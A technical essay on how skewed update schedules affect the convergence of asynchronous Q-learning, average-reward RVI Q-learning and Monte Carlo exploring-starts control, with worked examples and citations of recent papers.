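*Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning* gives the sharpest current bound of this kind for ordinary Q-learning on a single path through the states. Besides the smallest update frequency $\mu_{\min}$ and the target error $\varepsilon$, it depends on the effective horizon $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of future steps that count. For rewards between 0 and 1 and estimates that start at zero, the full bound is, up to logarithmic factors,

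$$\frac{H^4}{\mu_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2} + \mathfrak{h}_\star .$$

The first term is the number of updates needed to average out the noise. If $N$ pairs share the updates equally, $\mu_{\min} = 1/N$ and the term becomes $N H^4/\varepsilon^2$. Chen and colleagues give the same figure for a learner that draws a fresh sample of every pair from a simulator in each round. Skew therefore multiplies this term by $1/(N\mu_{\min})$. With 100 pairs, the rarest of which receives 0.01% of the updates, the factor is 100. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 has a larger effect, multiplying the term by 10,000.

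Chen and colleagues explain the link between the two settings by dividing the agent's path into windows, each long enough for even the rarest pair to receive a good number of updates. Learning over a window then resembles a shorter run in which every entry receives an update in every round. The windows have to be longer when the rarest pair comes up less often.

The second term, $\mathfrak{h}_\star$, is a hitting time, the largest expected number of steps from one state-action pair to another when the agent's path is read backwards. Earlier bounds instead used the mixing time, which is the number of steps until the agent's position no longer depends on where it started, and multiplied it by $H/\mu_{\min}$. The difference matters when an overseer alternates between tasks. Suppose an agent almost always switches between two states, with two equally likely actions in each. As the alternation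 becomes stricter, the mixing time grows without limit because the agent's position depends on its starting state for longer. The hitting time stays at 4, so a strict rotation between two sets of exercises is not a problem in itself.

Part of this slowdown comes from Q-learning itself rather than from the schedule. *Gaussian Approximation for Asynchronous Q-learning* (Rubtsov, Samsonov and colleagues, 2026) reviews the known results. In the worst case, ordinary Q-learning scales no better than $H^4$, while the best possible algorithm scales as $H^3$. Averaging all the tables Q-learning produces achieves $H^3$ under an extra assumption about the gap between the best and second-best actions.

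The agent can adapt to the overseer's schedule without knowing it. *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning* describes a rule that uses the first half of the data only to count how often each pair occurs. The agent then starts learning from zero on the second half, with a constant step size inversely proportional to the smallest count, up to a cap. The agent achieves the same bound without knowing $\mu_{\min}$ or the target accuracy. The proof assumes that the data come from one fixed policy, so it doesn't cover an overseer who changes the schedule halfway.

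The largest error in the table limits how much reward the agent can lose. Nanda and Chen show that if every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of its optimal value, the greedy policy is worth at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ less than an optimal one. If the largest error is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.18 at a discount factor of 0.9 and at most 1.98 at 0.99.

### Runs that stop early

Every training run ends, and the convergence theorem guarantees nothing about the table after a given number of updates. At the speeds worked out above, if training stops after 10,000 updates, the cart delivers under the equal schedule but still waits in the depot under the schedule with rare deliveries.

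Better step sizes cannot always fix this. *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning* constructs a problem with two states and two actions in which every reward is 1, so every optimal value is $H$. The estimates start at zero. Until a pair is updated, its estimate stays at zero and the largest error stays at $H$, whatever step sizes the agent uses. The probability that a pair still has no updates after $T$ steps is at least $e^{-8T/\mathfrak{h}_\star}$. For example, an agent that takes a rare action 0.2% of the time has about a 37% chance of never taking it in 500 steps.

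In long runs the skew shows up mainly in the precision of the estimates. Liu (2025), in *Central Limit Theorems for Asynchronous Averaged Q-Learning*, studies the average $\bar Q_K$ of the first $K$ tables, with step sizes proportional to $k^{-\beta}$ for $\beta$ between 0.5 and 1, where $k$ counts all updates. Under a condition on how the greedy policy changes near the optimal values,

$$\sqrt{K}\,(\bar Q_K - q_*) \;\longrightarrow\; \mathcal N\bigl(0,\;A^{-1}\Sigma A^{-\top}\bigr), \qquad A = D\,(I-\gamma P_*).$$

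Here $D$ is the diagonal matrix of update frequencies, $P_*$ describes the transitions between pairs under the optimal policy, and $\Sigma$ describes the noise in the updates. The frequencies affect the spread but not the centre, which is at the optimal values.

For the cart, all the noise comes from the delivery reward. After a million updates, the formula gives the averaged estimate of driving a standard deviation of about 0.013 if 10% of the updates go to delivering, and about 0.13 if 0.1% do. The share that goes to driving doesn't affect this figure, because the only uncertainty about driving is the value of what comes next. An overseer who wants a precise estimate for one pair may therefore need to supply more data about another.

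The normal approximation to the errors is also less reliable when some pairs are rarely updated. Liu's bound on the distance between the actual error distribution and the normal distribution shrinks only like $K^{-1/6}$, and it grows with the inverse square of the smallest frequency. Rubtsov and colleagues obtain the same $K^{-1/6}$ rate, up to logarithms, for a different measure of distance. Confidence intervals based on the normal distribution therefore need long runs, especially if the overseer rarely allows updates to some pairs.

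### Updates that become ever rarer

So far each pair has kept a fixed share of the updates, however small. Now suppose the overseer lets a pair's share fall towards zero, so that the $n$th update goes to this pair with probability $n^{-b}$. With a shared step size of $n^{-a}$, the expected sum of the steps it receives is

$$\sum_n n^{-b}\,n^{-a} = \sum_n n^{-(a+b)} ,$$

which is finite when $a+b$ exceeds 1. The number of updates, whose expected value is $\sum_n n^{-b}$, is still infinite when $b$ is at most 1. If both conditions hold, the pair goes on receiving updates for ever, and its value freezes anyway.

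A theorem of Karandikar and Vidyasagar covers a single estimate with well-behaved noise. The estimate converges to the correct value if its step sizes meet both Robbins-Monro conditions. If the step sizes have a finite sum, the theorem guarantees only that the estimate converges to some random value, which depends on where it started and on the rewards the agent saw.

Take $a = 1$ and $b = 1/2$, and suppose the estimate still has a gap to close after step 100. Between steps 100 and 10,000 the pair receives about 180 updates, and their step sizes add up to about 0.18. The infinitely many updates after step 10,000 add only 0.02. The remaining steps therefore total about 0.2. With a fixed target and no noise, the average fraction of the gap that stays open for ever is

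$$\prod_{n>100}\bigl(1-n^{-3/2}\bigr) \approx e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82 .$$

Even in the long run, the agent closes only about 18% of the gap, and individual runs differ from this by just a few percentage points. The result also depends on when the thinning starts. If the same schedule applies only from step 10,000, the remaining step sizes add up to 0.02 and the agent closes 2% of the remaining gap. Freezing an estimate does no harm if the overseer waits until it is accurate.

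The outcome depends on both the schedule and the step-size rule:

| Pair's chance of receiving update $n$ | Expected updates in the first million | Shared step $1/n$ | Shared step $n^{-0.6}$ | Own-count step $1/k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | converges | converges | converges |
| $n^{-0.3}$ | 22,600 | freezes | converges | converges |
| $n^{-0.5}$ | 2,000 | freezes | freezes | converges |
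| $n^{-1}$ | 14 | freezes | freezes | converges |
| $n^{-2}$ | 1.6 | freezes | freezes | freezes |

With a shared step of $1/n$, any power-law decline in update frequency freezes the value, even one as slow as $n^{-0.01}$. If the steps shrink more slowly, the frequency can fall faster without freezing the value. With steps of $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of updates that value has received, the estimate converges as long as the updates never stop.

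In the last row they do stop, and then no step-size rule helps. Nanda and Chen prove this with an example in which every reward is 1 and the future doesn't count, so the correct value of every state is 1. If the agent can leave some state and never return to it, then for some starting estimates the table always stays at least a fixed distance from the correct values, whatever the step sizes.

Frequencies can fade without an overseer, because an agent tries inferior actions less often as it grows more confident. They can also fade because an overseer interrupts the agent, as a later section discusses. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose exploration fades as they grow more confident. In its analysis, the gap between the contraction factor and 1 shrinks in proportion to the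 smallest frequency. With steady frequencies and steps proportional to $1/n$, the error bound falls like $n^{-0.5}$, up to logarithms. If the smallest frequency falls like $n^{-0.1}$, the weaker contraction raises the exponent from $-0.5$ to $-0.3$. To avoid freezing, the steps must also shrink no faster than $n^{-0.9}$, which raises the exponent to $-0.2$ at best. Halving the bound then takes at least 32 times as many updates, compared with four times as many when frequencies are steady.

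The agent may still do well while it learns. Singh and colleagues show that if it mixes random and estimate-based choices suitably, the total reward it loses over $N$ steps, compared with an optimal policy, grows roughly as $N^{9/10}$, so the average loss per step goes to zero. If the agent only makes choices weighted by its estimates, their bound on the loss can grow almost in proportion to $N$ when the best action is only slightly better than the next best.

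### What the agent does with a frozen value

Suppose an agent has one state, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The safe action gives a reward of 0.5 and the risky action gives a reward of 1. Always taking the risky action has a discounted return of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, which is the optimal value of the risky action. The optimal value of the safe action is $0.5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.5$, because the agent can take the risky action at every later step.

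If the overseer freezes the risky value at $c$ while the safe action receives plenty of updates, the safe estimate settles at $0.5$ plus $0.9$ times the larger of the two values.

| Risky value frozen at | Safe estimate settles at | Limit policy | Worth of that policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | safe | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | safe | 5 |
| 6 | 5.9 | risky | 10 |
| 20 | 18.5 | risky | 10 |
| not frozen (reaches 10) | 9.5 | risky | 10 |

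The agent's behaviour changes at $c = 5$, the value of always playing safe. If the estimated value of the risky action freezes at 6, the estimate is badly wrong but the policy is still optimal. If it freezes at 4, the agent always plays safe from then on and earns only half of what it could have.

The freezing schedule from the last example produces both extremes. Suppose the risky estimate is 0 at step 100 and the safe one has already settled at 5. The target for the risky action is then $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$. The agent closes 18% of the gap between the estimate and the target, so the risky estimate ends near 1 and the limit policy is safe. Suppose instead that the risky estimate is 20, perhaps because the designer set high starting values to encourage exploration. Its target is $1 + 0.9 \times 20 = 19$, which is only slightly lower and falls only as the estimate falls. The remaining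 steps bring the estimate down to about 19.8, and the agent takes the risky action permanently.

In this example the risky action is also the better one, so the high estimate does no harm. But if the risky action's reward were actually 0 and its estimate were frozen at 20, the safe estimate would still settle at 18.5, and the agent would keep choosing an action that earns nothing. An overseer who withholds data about a dangerous action to discourage it can therefore encourage it instead, depending on the agent's estimate when the data stopped.

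Own-count steps of $1/k$ prevent freezing, but learning can still be so slow that it looks frozen. While the risky action has the highest value, its target contains 0.9 times its own estimate, so an update with step size $1/k$ closes only $0.1/k$ of the distance to 10. That distance shrinks like $k^{-0.1}$, and halving it takes 1,024 times as many updates to the risky action. If the overseer also lets the action's share of updates fall like $n^{-1/2}$, the total number of updates has to grow about a millionfold to halve the distance. Rubtsov and colleagues discuss a schedule that avoids most of this slowdown, with steps proportional to $1/((1-\gamma)k)$. In the example, the steps are $10/k$, and once $k$ is above 10 the distance halves whenever $k$ doubles.

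### Removing an action from the maximum

An overseer who wants the agent to ignore the risky action has a more reliable option than starving it of updates. Batch-constrained Q-learning, a method for learning from a fixed log, changes the target to

$$R + \gamma \max_{b \in B(s')} Q(s',b),$$

where $B(s')$ is the set of actions that the log contains for state $s'$. The agent also restricts its own choices to this set. If the log has no risky actions, the safe estimate settles at $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$ and the agent plays safe, whether the table holds 0 or 20 for the risky action. The value of 5 is also correct for the smaller problem in which only the safe action exists. Without the constraint, the safe estimate of 18.5 in the table above is not the value of any policy.

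This requires changing the learning rule as well as the data. The agent must exclude the risky action from both its targets and its available choices, because an agent that excludes it only from its targets will still choose it whenever the action's stored value is above 5.

The constraint depends only on whether an action appears in the log, so a single record is enough to make an action available again. Suppose the cart's log contains many examples of waiting, driving and returning but only one delivery, and the agent replays the log until its estimates settle. If the customer was at home, delivering settles at 16 and driving at 8, twice their correct values, and the cart delivers. If the customer was out, the estimates settle where they did when the overseer discarded every successful delivery, and the cart stays in the depot.

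## Average-reward learning: when skew changes the preferred action

Skew cannot change the limit of discounted Q-learning, because the estimates in each target have a total weight below 1. Without a discount factor, the overseer's schedule can change which actions the agent ends up preferring. Designers may drop the discount factor for agents that run with no natural end, such as those that manage an inventory or route network traffic, if they want the highest reward per step over the long run, with later rewards counting as much as early ones. Under this average-reward goal, the delivery cart should still drive out and deliver, which earns 6 every two steps, or 3 per step, compared with 1 per step for waiting.

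### Why the contraction disappears

Let $H$ be the Bellman map with $\gamma = 1$, and let $r_*$ be the highest average reward that any policy can earn per step. The optimal values satisfy

$$H(Q)(s,a) - Q(s,a) = r_* \quad\text{for every pair.}$$

For the cart, one solution is $-2$ for waiting, 0 for driving, 3 for delivering and $-3$ for returning. Each average target is then 3 above its estimate. Adding 10 to every estimate also raises every target by 10, so the new table is another solution. Applying $H$ leaves the two tables 10 apart in every entry, so $H$ is not a contraction in any norm.

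The greedy policy depends only on differences between estimates, so theorists ignore any error common to all of them and measure the span, which is half the gap between the largest and smallest errors in the table. According to *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence*, $H$ is a contraction in this measure if any two pairs have some chance of leading to the same next state. The cart doesn't meet this condition because waiting always leads to the depot and driving always leads to the street.

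The simplest average-reward learner uses the ordinary Q-learning update with $\gamma = 1$. When its table is correct, each gap between target and estimate equals $r_*$ instead of zero, so the estimates keep moving. For example, with a single pair and a reward of 1, step sizes of $1/k$ make the estimate grow without limit, roughly like $\ln k$. This doesn't harm the policy if all the estimates rise at the same speed, but unequal effective rates make them rise at different speeds.

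### The wrong target

Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the update frequency of a pair. With a shared step size, its estimate rises at a speed proportional to $\mu(s,a)$ times its gap. The differences between estimates can settle only when this product has the same value $\kappa$ for every pair:

$$\mu(s,a)\,\bigl[H(Q)(s,a) - Q(s,a)\bigr] = \kappa .$$

*From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* proves that the simple learner with shared steps proportional to $1/n$ converges to a solution of this equation, assuming that $H$ is a contraction in the span. The proposition also states that no solution is correct unless all update frequencies are equal, but it omits an exception in the proof. If the best average reward $r_*$ is exactly zero, the products $\mu(s,a)\,r_*$ at a correct table are the same for all pairs, so the target does not move.

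Rearranging the equation shows what the agent learns instead:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) - \frac{\kappa}{\mu(s,a)} + \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_b Q(s',b).$$

The correct equation subtracts the same amount, $r_*$, for every pair. Here the amount subtracted is inversely proportional to the pair's update frequency. The equation has the same form as the one Yu and colleagues use for problems in which actions take different lengths of time, where the amount subtracted is the action's duration multiplied by the reward rate. An agent with shared steps therefore behaves as if an action with 1% of the updates took 100 units of time and one with 50% took 2. It maximises reward per unit of this fictitious time.

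### One state and two actions

As an example of the proposition, consider an agent with one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0.8. The overseer gives the better action 40% of the updates and the worse one 60%. If the two estimates start equal and the step size is 0.01, each target starts above its estimate by the action's reward. Over the next 100 updates, the better action's estimate rises by about $40 \times 0.01 \times 1 = 0.4$ and the worse action's by about $60 \times 0.01 \times 0.8 = 0.48$. The worse action's estimate moves ahead, and its lead settles at 0.2.

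With a single state, $\kappa$ equals the largest product of reward and frequency, and the agent ends up preferring the action with that product.

| Rewards (better, worse) | Update frequencies | Reward times frequency | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.8 | 50%, 50% | 0.5, 0.4 | better |
| 1, 0.8 | 40%, 60% | 0.4, 0.48 | worse |
| −1, −1.2 | 40%, 60% | −0.4, −0.72 | better |
| −1, −1.2 | 60%, 40% | −0.6, −0.48 | worse |

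In the first problem, the agent switches to the worse action once that action receives more than about 56% of the updates. Subtracting 2 from both rewards doesn't change which action is better, but it reverses the agent's choice under the same 40/60 split. This happens because extra data make an action more attractive when its reward is positive and less attractive when its reward is negative. An overseer can therefore lead the agent to prefer an action with a negative reward by withholding data about it. Skew can't reverse the order of two actions if one has a positive reward and the other a negative one.

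To predict the effect of a skew, an overseer therefore has to know where the designer set zero on the reward scale, a choice that is arbitrary in most other settings.

### Two states and a worse result

The skew can do more damage when actions also affect which state the agent reaches next. *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* tests the proposition in a simulation with a low-paying and a high-paying state. In the low state, both actions pay 1, but the right one leads to the high state with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2. In the high state, the right action pays 3 and the wrong one 2, and both lead back to the low state half the time. The data come from a fixed behaviour that takes the right action 20% of the time in each state. The agent learned the optimal policy with own-count steps, but a far from optimal one with shared steps.

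The equation with unequal charges explains why. The table gives the true average reward and the reward per unit of fictitious time for each of the four possible policies.

| Action in low state | Action in high state | Reward per step | Reward per fictitious unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 2.23 | 0.20 |
| right | wrong | 1.62 | 0.32 |
| wrong | right | 1.57 | 0.31 |
| wrong | wrong | 1.29 | 0.54 |

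The worst policy scores highest by the agent's measure, mainly because its actions appear most often in the data. The agent has in effect copied the behaviour that generated its data. If that behaviour had chosen both actions equally often, each of the four pairs would have received 25% of the updates and the shared step would have done no harm. This does not hold in general, because an agent that tries all actions equally often still visits some states more than others, which is enough to move the target.

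### Discount factors close to 1

In a simulation of the two-state problem with a discount factor of 0.99, both step-size rules led to the correct values. This fits the theory of discounted learning, but a skewed agent can prefer the wrong action for a long time before its values become correct.

In the one-state example with rewards of 1 and 0.8, a 40/60 split, a constant step size of 0.01 and estimates that start at zero, the agent on its average path prefers the worse action for about 11,800 updates if the discount factor is 0.99. With a discount factor of 0.999, it does so for about 116,000. This happens because the difference between the estimates adjusts quickly, while their common level takes a long time to reach its final value. Until the level is about halfway there, the estimates behave much as they would without discounting. If the overseer stops training during this phase, the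 agent makes the average-reward mistake even though its limit policy is correct.

### What own-count steps repair

If each pair's $k$-th update uses a step size of $1/k$, the differences in update frequency cancel, as they would with importance weights, and the learner again subtracts the same amount from every pair's reward. In the one-state example, the better action's estimate then settles 0.2 above the other's for any fixed split of updates the overseer chooses.

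Uneven data still slow the agent down. *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* uses steps proportional to $1/k$ and shows that the average squared error in the span falls like $1/n$, up to logarithms, if the constant of proportionality is large enough. In its bound, the number of updates needed for a given accuracy grows with the inverse square of the smallest frequency. Cutting the rarest pair's share from 10% to 1% multiplies this bound by 100, but multiplies the main term of the best discounted bound by only 10. The paper suggests that a sharper analysis could improve the bound, so part of the difference may come from the method of proof.

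The repair also needs a reasonably steady schedule. The overseer who favours two entries in turn, in ever longer phases, violates Borkar's conditions for steps of $1/k$. In the one-state example with rewards of 1 and 0.8, the simple learner would then change its preferred action during every phase, whereas discounted Q-learning would still converge to the right values.

### RVI Q-learning

A different repair is to remove the constant gap. Relative value iteration (RVI) is a classical method for average-reward problems that subtracts an estimate of $r_*$ from every target. Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar turned it into a learning method, RVI Q-learning, with the update

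$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[R + \max_b Q(s',b) - f(Q) - Q(s,a)\bigr].$$

The function $f$ computes the estimate of $r_*$ from the table. It may return the largest entry, the average of all entries or the value of a single chosen pair. Yu and colleagues allow many other choices. Their main requirement is that $f$ rises whenever every entry rises by the same amount. So if the whole table drifts upwards, $f(Q)$ grows and lowers the targets, counteracting the drift.

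For the cart, let $f$ be the highest estimate at the depot. At the fixed point, the estimates are 1 for waiting, 3 for driving, 6 for delivering and 0 for returning, so $f(Q) = 3$, the correct average reward. Every expected update is zero at this point, so skew cannot move the fixed points of RVI Q-learning, even with a shared step size. In the one-state example, if $f$ is the largest estimate, the two maxima in the target cancel and each estimate approaches its own reward, so the agent comes to prefer the better action under any schedule that keeps updating both.

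That example is unusually easy. In general, it is harder to show that the estimates reach a fixed point. The target gives the next state's estimate a weight of 1 and subtracts $f(Q)$, so the absolute values of the weights can add up to 2 or more, and the contraction argument for discounted learning does not apply. Yu and colleagues found that the original proof relied on an unproved claim that asynchronous estimates stay bounded, and that two later papers argued the point incorrectly. Yu and colleagues supplied the missing proof.

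The proof uses a test that Borkar and Sean Meyn devised for synchronous learning. When the estimates are very large, the rewards hardly matter, so the test sets all rewards to zero and checks whether the differential equation brings every table back to zero. RVI Q-learning passes because, without rewards, only tables with the same value everywhere could stay unchanged, and $f$ pushes these back to zero. However, the test assumes that all entries move at equal rates. Yu and colleagues therefore require own-count steps and a schedule that meets Borkar's conditions, which together make the rates equal in the long run.

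Under these conditions, $f(Q)$ converges to $r_*$ and the greedy policy is optimal from some point on. This holds whenever the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. The table itself may not converge. When several optimal policies keep to different parts of the state space, the correct tables can differ by more than a constant, and the estimates may drift slowly among them. Yu and colleagues show that smaller steps prevent this drift. For example, if $f$ is the largest entry, steps of $1/(Ak)$ with $A$ above 6 are enough, provided the selection of pairs eventually follows a fixed Markov chain that can reach every pair.

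### Skew that makes estimates diverge

The requirement of equal rates is more than a convenience for the proof. Consider two estimates with a fixed point at zero and effective rates $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = \lambda_1\,(x_1 - 3x_2), \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = \lambda_2\,(2x_1 - 3x_2).$$

As in the earlier example of estimates that spiral outwards, the first estimate's own updates drive it away from zero, and the second estimate can correct this only if it changes fast enough. For a linear system of two estimates, convergence requires the coefficient matrix to have a positive determinant and a negative diagonal sum. Here the determinant is $3\lambda_1\lambda_2$, which is always positive, and the diagonal sum is $\lambda_1 - 3\lambda_2$. The estimates therefore converge when the rates are equal and diverge when the first rate is more than three times the second.

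If the overseer gives the first estimate 90% of the updates, a shared step size makes the ratio of the rates 9 to 1, and the estimates diverge. Own-count steps of $k^{-0.6}$ lower the ratio to 2.4 to 1, and the estimates converge. But these steps only weaken the skew, so a 99/1 split raises the ratio to 6.3 to 1 and the estimates diverge again. With own-count steps of $1/k$, the estimates converge under either split.

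A matrix is called D-stable if the system converges for every choice of positive rates (D is the diagonal matrix of rates). With two estimates, this requires a positive determinant, no positive diagonal entries, and at least one negative diagonal entry. The system above fails because the diagonal entry for $x_1$ is 1. When the greedy actions stay the same, discounted Q-learning has a stronger property that implies D-stability. Each estimate's stabilizing effect on itself is larger than the combined effect of all the others on it, whatever its rate.

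RVI Q-learning doesn't always have this protection. Take the one-state example with rewards of 1 and 0.8 and let $f(Q)$ be three times the worse action's estimate minus the better action's estimate. Yu and colleagues' conditions allow this choice, because adding 1 to both estimates raises $f$ by 2. The fixed point is 0.8 for the better action and 0.6 for the worse one, which gives the right policy. Near it, the coefficients are

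$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -3 \\ 2 & -4 \end{pmatrix},$$

with the better action in the first row. The fixed point is stable under equal rates but unstable if the better action's estimate moves more than four times as fast as the other.

Suppose the overseer gives the better action 90% of the updates and the agent uses a constant step size of 0.01. The estimates swing around the fixed point in growing cycles. Once the swings are large, each cycle takes about 1,700 updates and roughly triples the error, and the agent's preference changes twice per cycle. The agent would have learned to prefer the better action if the overseer had split the updates equally.

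A designer can avoid this failure by choosing an $f$ without negative weights, such as the average. With one state and two actions, nearby estimates then converge to the fixed point for any positive rates. For larger problems, Yu and colleagues warn that the guarantees for discounted Q-learning under arbitrary schedules do not extend to these average-reward methods.

### Results from 2026

Recent work has removed other assumptions but kept the own-count steps. *Achieving $\varepsilon^{-2}$ Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle* does not assume that the Bellman map is a contraction in the span. It requires only one state that the agent can reach from every other state under every fixed policy. The cart fails the earlier test but meets this condition, because it always returns to the depot from the street.

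The method makes the environment "lazy", meaning that at each step the agent stays where it is with probability one half and otherwise moves as usual. The best actions remain the same, and the Bellman map becomes a contraction in a measure of error specific to the problem. In one version, the agent doesn't have to stand still, because its target averages the best estimates in the current and next states. The number of updates needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, the best possible rate, but the bound on that number also grows exponentially with the longest expected time to reach the special state. In the version where the agent does stand still, each additional step of that time multiplies the bound by 256.

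Laziness does not correct for skew. In the one-state example, standing still and moving are the same, so shared steps would still lead the agent to the wrong action. The paper therefore scales each pair's step by that pair's update count and calls this essential for reaching the correct target.

*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) extends RVI Q-learning to problems with irreversible decisions, such as a robot that descends a slope it cannot climb again. In such problems, the best achievable average reward depends on where the agent starts. The method divides the states into regions within which the agent can always undo a move. It runs RVI Q-learning inside each region and ordinary Q-learning on the smaller problem of whether to stay in a region or leave it. This smaller problem has an end point, so ordinary Q-learning converges on it under the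 same flexible schedules as in the discounted case. Inside a region, the stricter conditions on update frequencies still apply. The overseer may also have to start the agent in several places, because a single run may not supply data from every region.

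## Monte Carlo control: cycles and inferior limits

Own-count steps repair average-reward learning, but they can trap an agent that learns from whole episodes. In Monte Carlo control, an episode begins with some pair, and from then on the agent follows its current greedy policy. The discounted sum of the rewards is the return $G$, and the agent moves the first pair's estimate towards it:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[G - Q(s,a)\bigr].$$

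The policy changes as soon as another action has the highest estimate in some state. Theorists call this optimistic policy iteration, because the agent improves its policy before it has finished evaluating the old one. The best-known version is Monte Carlo exploring starts, in which every state-action pair must begin infinitely many episodes. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto called its convergence "one of the most fundamental open theoretical questions in reinforcement learning" in their standard textbook. Whether it converges depends on how the overseer chooses the starting pairs.

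### Targets that jump

A small change in the table changes Q-learning's targets only slightly. A Monte Carlo target contains no estimates from the table. Its average is the pair's value under the current policy, so it stays fixed until the policy changes and then jumps. If the delivery cart delivers whenever it is in the street, its average targets are as follows.

| Pair | Target while the cart prefers waiting | Target while it prefers driving |
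|---|---|---|
| depot, wait | 2 | 3 |
| depot, drive | 3.5 | 4 |
| street, deliver | 7 | 8 |
| street, return | 1 | 2 |

If the estimates for waiting and driving are almost equal, a change of 0.01 can reverse their order and move every target by 0.5 or 1. The map from estimates to targets is therefore not a contraction, so the proof for discounted Q-learning does not apply.

With real returns, the cart can also learn to leave the depot when the overseer blocks every update for delivering, which kept the Q-learning cart there. If the overseer lets episodes that begin with driving continue through the delivery, the return for driving includes the delivery reward. The estimate for driving then rises towards 3.5, passing the estimate of 2 for waiting, and the cart drives out.

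### Why equal updates converge

In *On the Convergence of Optimistic Policy Iteration*, Tsitsiklis (2002) proved convergence for discounted problems when every entry receives updates equally often. The basic version of the algorithm stores one value $V(s)$ for each state and finds the greedy policy $\pi$ by looking one step ahead with a known model. Let $T_\pi V$ be the result of taking one step under $\pi$ and then collecting the estimated value of the next state, and let $L$ be the best such look-ahead in each state. Since $\pi$ is greedy, $L = T_\pi V$.

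The proof tracks how far the estimates exceed the look-ahead. Leaving out the noise, an update with the same step size $\alpha$ in every state gives $V' = (1-\alpha)V + \alpha V_\pi$, where $V_\pi$ is the true value of the policy. One step under $\pi$ only averages over next states, so it preserves this mixture, and $T_\pi V' = (1-\alpha)L + \alpha V_\pi$. The new look-ahead $L'$ is at least as large as $T_\pi V'$. Therefore

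$$V' - L' \;\le\; V' - T_\pi V' \;=\; (1-\alpha)\,(V - L).$$

Any excess of the estimates over the look-ahead thus dies out. Once it has gone, taking one step or many under $\pi$ does not lower the estimates, so the policy's true value is at least $L$. The Monte Carlo targets are therefore at least as high as those of a method that moves towards $L$, which is a contraction and converges to the optimum. Since no policy is worth more than the optimum, the Monte Carlo estimates converge to it too.

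The argument fails if the step size differs between states. Suppose state A gives no reward and leads to state B, which gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, A is worth 9 and B is worth 10. Both estimates start at 0. If the agent updates both with a step size of 0.5, they become 4.5 and 5, and the look-ahead from A is $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, which matches its estimate. If the agent updates only A, the estimate is 4.5 but the look-ahead is 0. If the agent could then enter either state for the same immediate reward, it would choose A, although B is worth more.

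Isolated imbalances like this do no lasting harm if they cancel out. Tsitsiklis shows that the agent still converges when it updates one randomly chosen state at a time, provided that all states are equally likely to be chosen, and extends the result to tables with one value per state-action pair. If the probabilities are unequal but fixed, using a step size of $1/k$ for the $k$-th update of each state restores convergence by making the average learning rates equal across states. *Errata On the Convergence of Optimistic Policy Iteration* (Tsitsiklis, 2020) closes two gaps in the original proofs and leaves the results unchanged.

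Some environments need no such balance. *On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) proves that the textbook method, which averages all returns for each pair, converges under any choice of starting pairs if an optimal policy never returns to the same state within an episode. Blackjack is an example. The last decision in a hand has a target that doesn't depend on later choices, so its estimates settle first. The decision before it then has a stable target, and so on back to the start. The theorem doesn't cover the cart, which keeps returning to the depot.

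### Favouring the action the agent does not prefer

The first counterexample is in *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, the 1996 book by Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis (Example 5.12). *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough* (Oliviers and Vinnicombe, 2026) reduces it to one state and two actions. In the paper's simulations, the overseer starts 90% of episodes with the action the agent does not currently prefer.

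The same thing happens to the earlier agent with a safe action that pays 0.5, a risky action that pays 1, and a discount factor of 0.9:

| Agent currently prefers | Updates to risky | Updates to safe | Target for risky | Target for safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 90% | 10% | 5.5 | 5 |
| risky | 10% | 90% | 10 | 9.5 |

The risky action has the higher target in both rows. But if both estimates start at 0 and the agent uses small shared steps, it never prefers the risky action for long enough to learn that this policy is worth 10. While the agent prefers the safe action, the risky estimate stays close to its target of 5.5 and the safe estimate falls slowly towards 5. When the safe estimate drops below the risky one, the agent switches to the risky action. The safe action then gets 90% of the updates and its target rises to 9.5, so its estimate almost immediately exceeds the risky one and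 the agent switches back.

On average, both estimates settle at about 5.51, and the agent prefers the safe action during 98.6% of the updates. If the estimates start near their correct values of 10 and 9.5, the agent keeps preferring the risky action under the same overseer. In this example, an inferior tie exists whenever the overseer gives the unpreferred action more than about 56% of the updates.

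### Fixed but unequal frequencies

The overseer in that example reacts to the agent. Tsitsiklis left open whether a fixed skew can also prevent convergence when the agent uses a shared step size. Jun Liu (2020), in *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning with Monte Carlo Exploring Starts*, simulated a problem with two states in which staying costs 1 and moving to the other state costs nothing. With shared steps, the estimates appeared to converge only when the overseer chose both states equally often. This is weak evidence that a fixed skew prevents convergence, because steps that shrink like $1/n$ can make slow convergence look like no convergence. On the average path of this problem, the estimates reach the optimum as long as the overseer chooses both states with positive frequency.

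In *Scalar-Stepsize Nonuniform Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration*, Yuanlong Chen (2026) settled the question with a different problem, which has three states, two actions in each state and a discount factor of 0.95. The overseer chooses the states with fixed probabilities of 2%, 18% and 80%, whatever the agent does. Chen proves that, from suitable starting estimates and with small enough initial steps, the estimates have a positive probability of circling forever.

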